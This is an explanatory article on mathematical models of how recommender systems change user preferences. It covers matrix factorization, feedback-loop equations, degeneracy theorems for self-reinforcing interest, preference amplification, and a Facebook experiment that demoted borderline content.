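# Mathematical models of how recommendation changes user preferences

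## Recommenders, users and the loop between them

A recommender system, or recommender, is software that chooses a few items from a very large catalogue to show a particular person. The items may be films, songs, news stories, products or social media posts. The software chooses them using records of what that person and many others have clicked, watched, bought or rated. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, write that recommended items now make up the overwhelming majority of what people consume on online platforms.

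People can come to like what a recommender often shows them, or tire of it. When they do, the records of their behavior are partly a product of the algorithm's earlier choices. Engineers have mostly treated recommendation as a prediction problem, in which a better algorithm infers a person's existing tastes more accurately from those records. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi et al., 2025) describes a potentially endless feedback loop in which users' choices train the models and the models shape users' later preferences. Researchers write this loop as equations to study where a user's tastes end up under a given recommender, and whether they would have ended up there without it.

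### How a recommender scores items

Much of this work models the recommender on matrix factorization, a technique that came to dominate the field during the Netflix Prize, a competition in predicting film ratings that ran in the late 2000s. Koren, Bell and Volinsky, who had submitted winning entries, described the method in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (2009). The ratings form a table with a row for every user and a column for every film. Nearly all the cells are empty because no user has rated more than a small fraction of the films. Matrix factorization gives each user and each film a short list of numbers, typically 20 to 100, fitted so that together they reproduce the existing ratings. It then uses these numbers to fill in the empty cells.

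The film's list is its item vector, with one number for how strongly the film has each feature. The user's list is a preference vector, with one number for how much the user likes each feature. Nobody picks the features in advance. When Koren and colleagues factorized the Netflix data, the strongest feature ran from lowbrow comedy and horror to serious drama with strong female leads. But a feature can have no meaning a person would recognize.

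To score a film for a user, the system multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. This sum, the inner product, is the affinity, and a higher affinity means that the user likes the item more. For example, if the only features are comedy and violence, a user who likes jokes and dislikes bloodshed might have the estimated preference vector (0.8, −0.6), while a slapstick film has the item vector (0.9, 0.1) and a gangster film has (0.2, 0.9).

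Slapstick: 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.6) × 0.1 = 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66

Gangster: 0.8 × 0.2 + (−0.6) × 0.9 = 0.16 − 0.54 = −0.38

The predicted rating also needs a baseline, because some people rate harshly and some films please nearly everyone. In Koren and colleagues' example, the average film gets 3.7 stars, this film is rated 0.5 above average and the user rates 0.3 below average, so the baseline is 3.9 stars before accounting for the user's taste. If our slapstick film had the same baseline, its predicted rating would be 3.9 + 0.66 = 4.56 stars.

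Next comes the policy, the rule by which a recommender picks what to show. The plainest policy shows whatever has the highest score, here the slapstick film. Suppose the user watches it and gives it 4 stars. The prediction was too high, so the error is 4 − 4.56 = −0.56, and the system corrects its estimate:

new vector = old vector + γ × (error × item vector − λ × old vector)

The step size γ is small so that one rating cannot outweigh all the earlier ones. The penalty λ keeps the vector entries from growing large to fit noise in the data. With γ = 0.1 and λ = 0, the estimate moves from (0.8, −0.6) to about (0.75, −0.61), and the affinity for the slapstick film falls from 0.66 to 0.61. The same error also produces a small correction to the film's item vector.

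Recommenders on large platforms have changed since 2009. Most platforms now collect few star ratings and rely on implicit feedback such as purchases, searches and viewing time, and neural networks usually compute the vectors. In the "two-tower" architecture, which De Pasquale and colleagues call today's standard design, one network turns data about the user into a vector, a second does the same for the item, and the score is still typically an inner product. Newer generative recommenders, as *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) describes them, produce a sequence of item identifiers instead of searching for the nearest item vector. Theorists still usually start from the inner product, partly because they can prove things about it, and De Pasquale and colleagues think its geometry is still a good way to reason about the neural systems.

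### Letting the user change

In the worked example, only values inside the recommender changed. Watching the film did not change the user's tastes. Koren and colleagues let preference vectors vary over time, and mention a fan of psychological thrillers who becomes a fan of crime dramas a year later. But in their model the change depends only on the date, not on what the system recommended during that year.

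A model of the loop makes the recommendations one of the causes. Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, survey such models and put them into a common notation, which in a slightly lighter form comes to two equations:

User: xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, aₜ)

Recommender: θₜ₊₁ = h(θₜ, aₜ, yₜ)

The subscript t counts rounds of recommendation. The user state x represents what the person likes or believes at that moment, as either a preference vector or a single number. The update rule f gives the next user state from the present one and the content shown. The recommender's estimates are held in θ. The policy π uses them to pick the item, aₜ = π(θₜ), and the user's behavior y, such as a click or a rating, depends on the user state and the item, yₜ = g(xₜ, aₜ). These two relations make each equation depend on the other, so the system is a closed loop. Fuller versions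 add random noise, and some add a third equation for creators, the people and firms whose content the recommender distributes.

Dean and colleagues illustrate the notation with a model of boredom. The user state x is an attention span, which halves each round and recovers by the quality q of the video shown, so xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + q. Watch time is q times x. If quality stays at 1, an attention span that starts at 4 falls to 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on toward 2, while one that starts at 0 rises toward 2. An attention span of exactly 2 doesn't change, because 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2. A state that the loop leaves unchanged is called a fixed point. This one is stable, which means that small disturbances stay small, and in this example each round halves the distance to it. Convergence means that the state gets ever closer to some value as the rounds go by.

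The same toy model gives a first reason to care about the loop. If quality rises from 1 to 2 once the user has settled, watch time immediately doubles from 2 to 4. The user's attention span then grows too, which raises watch time to 6, then 7, and eventually 8. An experiment that stopped after one round would measure only a third of the eventual gain.

De Pasquale and colleagues work through a case with a less comfortable ending. A user's opinion x lies between 0 and 1, the recommender shows content with stance r, and the opinion moves a fraction α of the way toward it:

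xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αr

To maximize engagement, the policy shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user who starts at 0.52 moves to 0.57, then 0.61, and reaches 0.98 after thirty rounds. A user who starts at 0.48 falls to 0.02 in the same time. Both 0 and 1 are stable fixed points, and users who start almost equal can end up at opposite ones.

Opinions become extreme because users move toward what they see and the policy shows them content more extreme than their own opinions. The update rule alone does not cause this. If everyone sees content of stance 0.5, the same rule brings everyone to 0.5. De Pasquale and colleagues also try a policy that shows a random item some of the time. If it does so in one round out of five, the average stance shown to a user above 0.5 drops from 1 to 0.9, and the user's opinion hovers around 0.9 for as long as it stays above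 0.5. Engagement is lower under this policy in their simulations.

### Taste, estimate and behavior

The notation uses separate letters for the user's true preference (x), the system's estimate of it (contained in θ) and the observed behavior (y), because confusing them is the easiest way to misread this literature.

The opinion example merges the first two, since its policy acts on x directly, as though a platform could read opinions without error. Suppose instead that the policy acts on an estimate, and that a user's true opinion is 0.52 but the system estimates it as 0.48. The policy shows r = 0, and the opinion falls to 0.9 × 0.52 = 0.47. The opinion and the estimate are now both below the threshold, and every later recommendation lowers the opinion further. Someone who audited the system after thirty rounds would find it accurate about this user, and couldn't tell from the final state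 that the initial estimate was wrong.

Behavior is at best a noisy measure of taste. In the DeepMind simulations in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), a user with interest μ in an item clicks on it with probability 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). If the affinities from the film example were true interests, the user would click on the slapstick film 66% of the time and on the gangster film 41% of the time, so a single click is weak evidence of interest. A missing click can be even weaker evidence, because people cannot click on what the system never showed them. De Pasquale and colleagues also note, although their own example leaves this out, that people engage with content that offends or enrages them, so a click need not signal agreement.

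If a user's clicks on comedy double over a year, the user may have come to like comedy more, or the recommender may have discovered an existing liking and started to serve it. A click log alone is consistent with both explanations. Because of this distinction, Dean and colleagues leave some well-known work out of their survey, including a 2018 model by Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt in which only the system's estimates change. Such a model contains a feedback loop that can do harm, but we cannot use it to tell whether anyone's preferences changed.

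### Echo chambers and filter bubbles

Jiang and colleagues distinguish echo chambers from filter bubbles, two terms that people often use interchangeably. They define an echo chamber as the reinforcement of a user's interest, for or against, by repeated exposure to an item or a category of items. This widens Cass Sunstein's definition, which concerned political opinion. They use "filter bubble", Eli Pariser's term, to mean only that the system selects limited content to show. In the notation above, echo chambers are a property of the update rule f, and filter bubbles of the policy π.

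Filter bubbles and echo chambers can occur separately. A feed that shows only chess videos is a filter bubble, even if the viewer's liking for chess never changes. If a person's interest grows with every exposure, they are in an echo chamber, even when the videos are chosen at random. A more varied feed removes the filter bubble by definition, but its effect on the echo chamber depends on how the user reacts to what the feed now contains.

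Other authors define these terms differently. *Recommendation with Generative Models* (2024) follows the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen in saying that an echo chamber actively excludes and discredits outside voices, while a filter bubble only limits exposure to them. De Pasquale and colleagues define an echo chamber as an environment in which a user encounters only views like their own, which is close to what Jiang and colleagues would call a filter bubble. An empirical paper that reports an "echo chamber" may therefore have measured exposure or trust rather than taste. The definitions of Jiang and colleagues are best for mathematical purposes because each term then corresponds to one equation.

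### What the models are for, and what each one must decide

Dean and colleagues list four uses for these models. The first is to specify the interaction, for instance in a simulator where engineers can test an algorithm before release. This requires a model detailed enough to determine every user reaction. The second is to monitor a real system, either by estimating from data how strongly recommendations influence people or by finding that the model fails. Leqi and colleagues did the latter in 2023 when they tested the common assumption that a user's response to a given kind of item follows a fixed distribution, and found that it did not hold. The third is to anticipate what an algorithm would do if deployed, for which Dean and colleagues recommend simple models that isolate one cause. The fourth is to control the outcome, through a different policy or through interface design and regulation.

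They found that work on recommenders concentrates on anticipating and controlling, with little attention to the other two. This is a weakness because theorems show what follows if people update their tastes in a certain way, and measurement is needed to establish whether they do.

The answers also depend on choices every modeler has to make, including what the state represents. Many models track liking, as a single number or a preference vector. Others, according to the survey, track how often or how recently the user has seen a kind of item, and have enjoyment decline with repetition. Models of the second kind assume that users get bored, so it is unsurprising when they recommend variety.

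Another modelling choice is whether the user's starting opinion continues to influence them. In the opinion example, each update depends only on the present opinion and the present item. A model can add an anchor for each user, a starting view that keeps pulling the opinion back. If the anchor pulls as strongly as the content does, at 0.1 per round, the user who began at 0.52 settles at 0.76 instead of 1, and the one who began at 0.48 settles at 0.24 instead of 0. They still move apart, but much less.

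The last choice is whether the state has bounds. An opinion modeled as a number between 0 and 1 can get no more extreme than 0 or 1. Dean and Morgenstern (2022) model biased assimilation, in which people move toward content they agree with and away from content they disagree with. They keep the preference vector at length 1, so only its direction can change. The film-goer at (0.8, −0.6) could then raise the comedy number to 0.9 only if the aversion to violence shrank from 0.6 to about 0.44. Jiang and colleagues let interest be any real number, so it can grow without limit, although they note that their results extend to a bounded open interval.

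## Interest that grows with repeated exposure

In the opinion example, the user moved toward whatever the recommender showed, but in the model by Jiang and colleagues, the direction depends on the user's reaction. Their user state is a list of interests, one number per item, where an item can be a single video or a whole category such as cookery. As before, the user clicks on an item with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−μ)), where μ is the user's current interest in it. In the version they simulate, a click adds δ to that interest and not clicking subtracts δ. Interest in items that the system does not show stays the same.

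Each item has its own δ. Take δ = 0.01 and an interest of 0.5. The user clicks 62% of the time, so the interest rises by 0.01 with probability 0.62 and falls by 0.01 with probability 0.38. In general:

expected step = δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1)

Here the drift is about 0.0024. It is −0.0024 at an interest of −0.5 and zero at an interest of zero. The interest follows a random walk that drifts away from zero, so mild likes and dislikes both tend to strengthen.

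Chance affects the outcome most near the start. If the system keeps showing the same item, an interest that begins at 0.1 has about an 84% chance of growing without limit and a 16% chance of turning into an ever stronger dislike, while an interest that begins at 0.5 almost certainly grows.

### Weak and strong degeneracy

Jiang and colleagues measure how far a user has moved by the distance between the present interests and the initial ones:

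‖μₜ − μ₀‖ = √(sum over items of (present interest − initial interest)²)

The user's interests are weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, the limit superior of this distance is infinite, meaning that however large a bound is chosen, the distance exceeds it at some time. They are strongly degenerate if, with probability 1, the distance tends to infinity, meaning that for every bound there is a time after which the distance stays above it.

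Both theorems concern a single item that the system shows repeatedly. The function F(μ, x) gives the probability that the next step is at most x when the interest is μ.

- Theorem 1 (weak degeneracy) assumes that F is continuous at (μ, 0) for every μ, and that some threshold μ° exists with F(μ, 0) < 1 at or above it and F(μ, 0) > 0 at or below it. In words, the interest always has some chance of rising when it is above the threshold and some chance of falling when it is below.
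- Theorem 2 (strong degeneracy) also assumes that no step exceeds a fixed size, and that for some ε > 0 the expected step is greater than ε at all sufficiently high interests and less than −ε at all sufficiently low ones. The interest then goes to plus infinity or minus infinity with probability 1.

The walk in Theorem 1 eventually escapes any bound B. With the threshold at zero, the continuity condition guarantees a small ε such that, anywhere between −B and B, the interest has at least probability ε of moving outward by at least ε. About B/ε such moves in a row carry it past the bound, so every stretch of n = 1 + B/ε showings has at least probability εⁿ of producing an escape. This minimum is the same for every stretch, so the probability of staying inside for k stretches is at most (1 − εⁿ)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows.

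Theorem 2 also depends on the drift. Far from zero, the expected steps add up to more than εt after t showings, while the random part of their sum grows more slowly than t. Each time the interest gets far enough from zero, it has a better than even chance of never returning, so it must eventually stop returning.

### Items that keep coming back to zero

Theorem 1 does not establish how long an escape takes or whether the interest stays away afterwards. This matters for the simulation because Jiang and colleagues draw each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half the items get a negative δ.

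With δ = −0.01, a click lowers the interest and a missing click raises it. The expected step is now −0.0024 at an interest of 0.5 and +0.0024 at −0.5, so the drift points back toward zero from both sides. Theorem 1 still applies because the interest can always move either way, but Theorem 2 does not because its drift condition fails. *Rate of escape and central limit theorem for the supercritical Lamperti problem* (2009) summarizes a standard result from probability theory for this case: a walk that drifts steadily inward whenever it is far out keeps returning, and the share of time it spends far away decays exponentially with distance.

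For this update rule the long-run behavior has an exact formula. The share of showings that find the interest at level μ is proportional to

e^(−μ²/(2|δ|)) × cosh(μ/2)

This is very nearly a bell curve around zero with standard deviation √|δ|. For δ = −0.01, the standard deviation is 0.1, so the interest is within 0.2 of zero about 95% of the time and the user clicks on roughly half the showings. The interest is as high as 1 in only about one of every 10²³ showings. The item is still weakly degenerate, because if the showings continue forever, the interest will eventually exceed any number.

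In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, interest goes to plus or minus infinity only for the items with positive δ. They write, incorrectly, that by Theorem 2 this happens for every item.

Negative δ describes an ordinary case, a user who tires of an item after enjoying it and wants it again after a break. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people quickly get bored of very similar recommendations. A follow-up by Khritankov and Pilkevich (2021), *Existence conditions for hidden feedback loops in online recommender systems*, draws δ only from between 0 and 0.01, so every item reinforces itself. *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems* (Noordeh, Levin and colleagues, 2020) overstates the DeepMind finding when it reports that degenerate loops are an intrinsic feature of recommenders. In the theorems, degeneracy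 is a property of certain users, and a recommender's loop degenerates because of them.

### How much of the divergence reaches behavior

An appendix to the paper covers a version without randomness, μₜ₊₁ = (1 + k)μₜ + b, which has a fixed point at −b/k. The interest converges to this point if k is between −2 and 0, moves away from it exponentially if k is positive, and overshoots it by more each time if k is below −2.

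Suppose b = 0 and k = 0.01, so that interest grows 1% with each showing. An interest of 0.5 reaches 5 after about 231 showings, since 1.01²³¹ is close to 10. If clicks follow the same formula as before, the click probability rises from 62% to 99.3% over those showings. Another 231 showings raise the interest to 50 but can add at most 0.7 percentage points to the click probability. Someone who saw only the clicks would therefore think the interest had grown for a while and then leveled off.

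Infinity therefore appears in these theorems partly because of the scale on which interest is measured. In the extension to bounded interests, if the state is the click probability itself, degeneracy means that this probability comes arbitrarily close to 0 or 1. The worrying change happens early, while the user is still going from clicking sometimes to clicking nearly always.

### Five policies and how fast they degenerate

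To compare policies, Jiang and colleagues simulated a user facing a fixed pool of 100 items, with initial interests drawn between −1 and 1. The system served 5 items per step for 5,000 steps, and they averaged the results over 30 runs. They measured the speed of degeneracy as ‖μₜ − μ₀‖ divided by t. Two of the five policies are bandit algorithms, which learn click rates by trial and have to divide their showings between items that have done well and items they know little about. From fastest to slowest, the ranking was:

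| Policy | What it serves |
|---|---|
| Optimal Oracle | The items with the highest δ, which it knows exactly |
| Oracle | The items with the highest present interest, which it knows exactly |
| Thompson sampling | The items with the highest click rates in a random draw from what the clicks so far make plausible |
| Upper confidence bound (UCB) | Items it has never shown, then those with the best click rate plus a bonus for having had few showings |
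| Random | Any five items, with equal probability |

The Optimal Oracle was the fastest by a wide margin. Both bandit algorithms soon settled on the five items that reinforced themselves most. Random selection shows each item about 250 times in 5,000 steps, so interest in an item can move by only about 2.5, whereas interest in an item shown at every step can move by 50. The mistake about negative δ does not change this ranking, because the other four policies mostly end up showing items with positive δ, and Random, where about half the showings go to items whose interest hovers near zero, was already last.

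An accurate model speeds up degeneracy because it finds the items that the user is most likely to click, and the click then raises the user's interest further. If the Oracle serves an item with high interest and a positive δ, the user probably clicks, the interest rises and the item keeps its place. An item with a negative δ sinks when the user clicks on it and eventually loses its place. The surfacing assumption of Jiang and colleagues is that, after some time, the fastest-growing items occupy the top of the list. If this holds, degeneracy is fastest when the system knows the user's interests perfectly and always serves the favorites.

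In the simulation it holds only partly, which explains the gap between the two oracles. The ordinary Oracle can keep recommending an item that started near 1 and grows slowly, and never recommend one that started at 0.3 and would have grown several times as fast.

They also say that the Optimal Oracle maximizes long-term clicks, but their own plots are evidence against this. The user's interest in some of the items it serves falls far below zero, where the user almost never clicks. A high δ amplifies dislike as much as liking, and this policy keeps serving an item whether interest in it rises or falls.

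Exploration, which means deliberately recommending items that do not currently look best, can speed up or slow down degeneracy. Jiang and colleagues added random noise to the Oracle's scores and ran it for 20,000 steps. Some noise made degeneracy faster than no noise, because it made the Oracle more likely to show neglected items for which interest grows quickly. Adding more noise beyond that slowed degeneracy, because it spread recommendations over more items. For items that reinforce themselves, even completely random selection only slows degeneracy.

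The measure leaves out the downsides of exploration for the user. *Modeling User Exploration Saturation* (2026) tested several recommendation models on listening data from the music service Last.fm. One model, based on matrix factorization, correctly predicted the user's next choice steadily less often as exploration increased.

### Why the pool has to grow

A large pool of items delays degeneracy under UCB, which has to try every item once. With 10,000 items and 5 places per step, that alone takes 2,000 steps, and degeneracy had still not picked up after 5,000. But both oracles degenerated faster with a larger pool because it contained more extreme items.

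Jiang and colleagues propose stopping degeneracy altogether by limiting how often the system shows each item. The system shows five items per step, so it fills 5t places in t steps. If no item may appear more than 100 times, the system needs at least 5t/100 items, or one new item every 20 steps. Any fixed cap requires the pool of items to grow in proportion to time, though possibly at a low rate.

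They argue that in a pool growing more slowly than this, some item must appear infinitely often. That is true of a fixed pool but not necessarily of a slowly growing one, because the system could retire each item after a finite run and move on to the next. Their conclusion still holds, because the runs would have to get longer and longer, and with reinforcing items the largest interest would then exceed every bound.

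Linear growth of the item pool is necessary but not enough, because the policy must also recommend the new items. In simulations of 10,000 steps, both oracles degenerated at every growth rate tested because they kept recommending old favorites. Thompson sampling stopped degenerating only when the pool grew linearly. Random selection and UCB appeared to stop even when the pool grew with the square root of time, although UCB's curve still rose slightly.

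For Random, "stopped" means "slowed", because in both growing pools the number of times it shows each original item keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly. Over those 10,000 steps, it shows each original item about 500 times if the pool stays at 100, about 130 times under square-root growth and about 6 times under linear growth of 5 items per step.

A growing pool is the only complete remedy for a user who never forgets. Khritankov and Pilkevich studied a user who sometimes forgets. At each step, with some probability, this user's interest drops wholly or partly back to its initial range, perhaps because the user has satisfied it or found a competing interest. If a full reset has a 1% chance at each step and the average δ is 0.005, their formula limits the average gain in interest to 0.005 × 99, or about 0.5. In their simulations, which used a fixed pool of at most ten items, this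 bound held for all four policies they tried. Random noise without resets slowed the growth but did not stop it. Theorem 1 still holds for the forgetful user because a long enough run without a reset will eventually happen. This is another reason to treat weak degeneracy as relatively unimportant.

### Unrelated items and a solitary user

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, object that the theory has no systematic policy and assumes that the system shows each item infinitely often. This is a fair criticism of the theorems but less fair of the simulation, in which the policy decides what the user sees. Their more serious objection is that the items are independent, so a click on one horror film gives no information about the user's interest in another. Real recommenders generalize across similar items, as the one in their own model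 does. Independence also means that interests never compete for time or attention, so a simulated user's interest in fifty things can grow without limit at the same time.

Jiang and colleagues' model also has only one user, who never notices the drift and resists it. In practice, one person's clicks affect what others see. Jiang and colleagues left that case for later, and *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) takes it up. In *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model people who click less when their opinions have moved too far, and derive conditions under which clicking less leaves these people better off even though they consume less.

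The model also needs a way to observe interest, which is known in a simulation but has to be inferred from real data. When Jiang and colleagues tried their models on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, the result depended on which measure they used as a stand-in for interest, and they called it inconclusive. The choice of measure also mattered in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, where Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found stronger signs of self-reinforcing interest in clicks than in purchases in logs from the shopping platform Taobao.

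## Preference amplification when the recommender learns from feedback

Kalimeris and colleagues model a recommender that has to learn a user's interests from their reactions. They use the model to study preference amplification, in which the feedback loop between user and recommender strengthens an existing taste. They also tried a remedy on Facebook's video recommender.

### One round of the loop

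The score of an item x is its affinity with the estimated preference vector u, s = u·x, and the predicted probability of a like follows from the earlier click formula, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The policy does not always show the top item. It picks one at random, using a rule called softmax:

probability of showing x = e^(βs) / (sum of e^(βs) over all items)

The steepness β controls how strongly the policy favors high scores. If the catalogue held only the slapstick film (score 0.66) and the gangster film (−0.38), the policy would recommend the slapstick film 63% of the time at β = 0.5 and 89% of the time at β = 2.

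The user's true probability of liking the item, π, differs from the prediction:

π(x) = σ(s) + γ × α × r(s), where r(s) = K s e^(−s²)

The drift function r has the same sign as the score, so the user likes high-scoring items a little more than predicted and low-scoring items a little less. The constant K ≈ 2.33 scales r so that it peaks at 1, at a score of about 0.71. Beyond the peak the drift fades, on the assumption that people with a firm opinion rarely change it. The sensitivity γ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly this user drifts. The factor α is 1 − σ(s) for positive scores and σ(s) for negative ones, which keeps π between 0 and 1.

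For a user with γ = 0.5, the system predicts a probability of 66% for the slapstick film, but the true probability is 83%. For the gangster film, it predicts 41%, but the true probability is 25%. At a score of 3, the predicted and true probabilities differ by only 0.002 percentage points.

Finally, the system corrects its estimate by gradient descent with learning rate η:

new u = u + η × average over shown items of (π(x) − σ(s)) x

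This is the correction from the film-rating example without the penalty term, averaged over what the system might show and how the user might react. With β = 1 and η = 1, the estimate in the two-film catalogue moves from (0.8, −0.6) to about (0.90, −0.62), and its length, or norm, grows from 1 to 1.10.

### Why the vector keeps growing

Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the norm grows in every round, whatever the starting vector, unless it is exactly zero. They use eigenvalues, but there is a shorter route. The gap π(x) − σ(s) is always a positive number c times s. If g is the average correction, then

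u·g = sum over items of (probability of showing x) × c × s²

No term in this sum is negative, so it is zero only if every score is zero. When the item vectors together span all the features, that requires u = 0. Zero is therefore the only fixed point. Everywhere else,

‖u + ηg‖² = ‖u‖² + 2η(u·g) + η²‖g‖² > ‖u‖²

The result concerns the averaged update. In a single real round, a user may dislike a high-scoring item, and the vector can then shrink.

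The vector grows because each time the system raises its estimate, the user's liking moves ahead again, so the predictions always lag behind. This drift is the only cause of amplification in the model. If γ is 0, the predictions are correct by definition and every vector is a fixed point. If γ were negative, as for a user who tires of favorites, a small learning rate would bring the vector back toward zero.

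According to a further lemma, each nonzero score grows and keeps its sign if the features are uncorrelated across the catalogue (XXᵀ = I, where the columns of X are the item vectors). The proof works only if the number of items equals the number of features, but real catalogues have far more items. In a counterexample with three items, the item vectors have length 0.816 and lie in a plane, 120° apart. The user vector has length 1 and lies at 35° from the first, so the scores are 0.67, 0.07 and −0.74. With β = 1, γ = 0.5 and η = 1, the second score falls from 0.071 to 0.055, because the policy mostly shows the first item and learning about that item lowers the second item's score.

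### How far it grows

A number can increase forever without passing a given bound. If the item vectors have length at most 1, each correction has length at most γ/2 before it is multiplied by the learning rate, so the estimate moves at most γ/2 times the sum of all the learning rates. With γ = 0.5 and a learning rate that starts at 1 and halves each round, the sum is 2 and the estimate moves at most 0.5.

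Under such a schedule, a small disturbance from zero also stays small, so zero is stable but not attracting. Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) overstate the result when they write in Facebook's summary of the work, *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, that no fixed point exists.

If the learning rates sum to infinity, as they do when η is constant, the norm eventually exceeds any bound B. While the norm is between its starting value and B, u·g has a positive minimum m, so each round adds at least 2ηm to the squared norm.

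Kalimeris and colleagues leave the speed of this growth as an open question. It can be worked out for a single item of length 1 and a constant η. For large s, α is close to e^(−s), so the score rises per round by about

ds/dt ≈ ηγK s e^(−s² − s)

Turning this around and integrating gives

t ≈ e^(s² + s) / (ηγK s(2s + 1))

The term s² dominates the logarithm of the right-hand side, so s grows only about as fast as √(log t). With η = 1 and γ = 0.5, a score that starts at 0.66 reaches 2 after about 50 rounds, 3 after about 7,800 and 4 after about 12.5 million. At a score of 4, the predicted probability of a like is 98%. The degeneracy theorem for interests that go to infinity does not apply to this user, because it requires the expected step to stay above a fixed size.

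A large, varied catalogue can make the norm grow faster, because the user is always undecided about some items. If the policy picks uniformly from a continuous spread of items, a similar calculation gives growth like the cube root of t. A steep policy slows this growth by rarely showing such items.

### A user without a separate memory

The formula for π contains the system's own score s, so in the notation of the general loop, the user state x is a function of the estimate θ. For example, if a platform loses its data on a devoted chess fan and resets u to zero, every score becomes zero, and in this model the fan then likes every item, including chess videos, half the time.

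Kalimeris and colleagues introduce this link because a system could never settle if users behaved arbitrarily. But the link also limits the gap between prediction and truth to at most γ/2, so the system can never be badly wrong about anyone. The proof therefore covers an estimate that keeps moving toward a preference slightly ahead of it, but does not cover a taste that exists independently of the estimate.

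### Simulations

The simulations used 15 features and four catalogues. Two catalogues were synthetic, with 100,000 items each, and in one of these about 1% of the items represented problematic content. The other two came from MovieLens films and a Yahoo collection of song ratings. Kalimeris and colleagues fitted starting vectors to the real ratings of the 50 most active users, which made the starting point realistic. But they generated every later reaction from the drift formula, so the real data provide no evidence about how people change.

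In all four catalogues the norm grew, and the average probability of a like moved toward 1 for items with positive scores and toward 0 for the rest. Recommendations also concentrated on the 5% of items closest to the user's initial vector. More sensitive users moved faster. When the system learned from 30 random reactions per round instead of the average, the norm still grew, but the concentration was weaker and varied widely between runs.

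A steeper policy concentrated the recommendations faster everywhere, but in the synthetic catalogues it made the norm grow more slowly. This is probably because it showed mostly favorites, and the user's opinion of favorites hardly changes. In larger versions of the catalogue with problematic content, the vector barely moved because the user's favorites started with very high scores.

### Two remedies and a platform experiment

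Kalimeris and colleagues first tried removing problematic items from the simulated catalogue. They cut the share of such items from 1% to as little as 0.1%, but the probability of showing one to an interested user still rose over time, because ordinary items that resembled the problematic ones led the user toward them. This user liked the features of the problematic items from the start, so the simulation does not establish that a recommender leads uninterested people to such content. Audits of real platforms could test that.

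The second remedy was to make the system learn more slowly. One schedule divided the learning rate by 2 after 20 rounds, by 3 after 40 and so on, which kept recommendations more varied. The sum of these rates is still infinite, so the schedule delays growth but does not bound it. Part of the protection it gives the user also comes from how the model is built, because the user's taste in this model cannot move far ahead of the system's estimate.

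The Facebook experiment used a simpler intervention on videos with borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allowed. The researchers selected users for whom such videos had averaged more than 25% of what they saw over a week, and multiplied the videos' scores by 0.1 for half of these users. The experiment ran for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each group. The treated group saw progressively less of this content than the control group, and the difference was statistically significant. The treated group's overall interactions, such as likes and comments, rose by up to 2%, which Bhagat and colleagues report as "+2%".

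This is good evidence that a platform can demote a category for heavily exposed users without losing engagement, at least for three weeks. It doesn't test preference amplification, because nobody measured taste, and the demotion and the system's learning could together explain both the lower exposure and its gradual decline. To detect a change in taste, the researchers would have had to restore the normal ranking afterward and compare what the two groups chose.

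The rise in engagement is even slight evidence against the model. Someone with a strongly amplified taste for these videos should like nearly all of them, so replacing some with other videos should reduce the number of likes. An increase is more consistent with users having grown tired of the content, or with the system having overestimated their interest from the start.

### When user and system change at different speeds

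*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* gives the user a separate preference vector v, which moves toward whatever the system shows. The system uses the same softmax policy and fits its estimate u to all past ratings, on the false assumption that v never changes. Both adjust less and less as time passes. The ratio ρ measures how fast the user changes relative to the system. With a single feature and items at +1 and −1, the averaged equations are

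System: du/dt = v − u

User: dv/dt = ρ(m(u) − v)

Here m(u) is the average item the policy shows, which in this example is tanh(βu). At a fixed point, u = v = m(v), so the estimate is correct and the user's taste equals the average of what they see. The ratio ρ does not appear in this condition, so relative speed changes the path but not the set of possible endpoints. The same holds with many features and items.

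That set depends on the steepness β. With items at +1 and −1, every user ends at 0 if β is at most 1. At β = 2 there are three fixed points, at 0 and about ±0.96. A theorem guarantees a single fixed point whenever β is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix of item vectors can stretch a vector. Users can still converge to the same point when β is well above this bound. In one simulation where the bound was 1, three users with different initial tastes did so at β = 7 and ended at different points only at β = 8.

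Another theorem in the analysis, that all these fixed points are stable, is false. At β = 2, if the user's preference and the recommender's estimate of it both move from 0 to 0.01, the recommended content averages 0.02, which pulls the preference further from 0.

Speed can also determine which endpoint a user reaches, even though the possible endpoints are the same at every speed. Suppose β = 2, the user starts at 0.5, and the system's initial estimate is −0.2. If ρ = 0.01, the system corrects its estimate before the user has moved much, and the user ends at +0.96. If ρ = 10, the user adapts to the wrong recommendations before the system corrects its estimate, and ends at −0.96.

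When a recommender learns from several users, one user's data can shape another's tastes. In a simulation of three users, the system had almost identical descriptions of the first and third. When the third user made 2% of the visits and the others made 49% each, the first and third got similar recommendations and ended with similar tastes. When the first and third made 49% each and the second made 2%, the system told the first and third apart and their tastes diverged.

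### Some algorithms amplify and others dampen

The influence of frequent users also appears in real ratings, without any change in taste. *Crank up the volume* (Lin, Mobasher and colleagues, 2019) compared a genre's share of people's MovieLens histories with its share of the recommendations from different algorithms. In the first test, 981 men's choices between Action and Romance films were 72% Action, while 278 women split almost evenly.

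Two nearest-neighbor methods, which recommend from the ratings of similar users or similar films, raised the share of Action for both groups. They amplified the men's preference for Action and also favored it for the women, whose histories showed no such preference. Lin and colleagues suggest that this happens because most of the neighbors come from the majority group.

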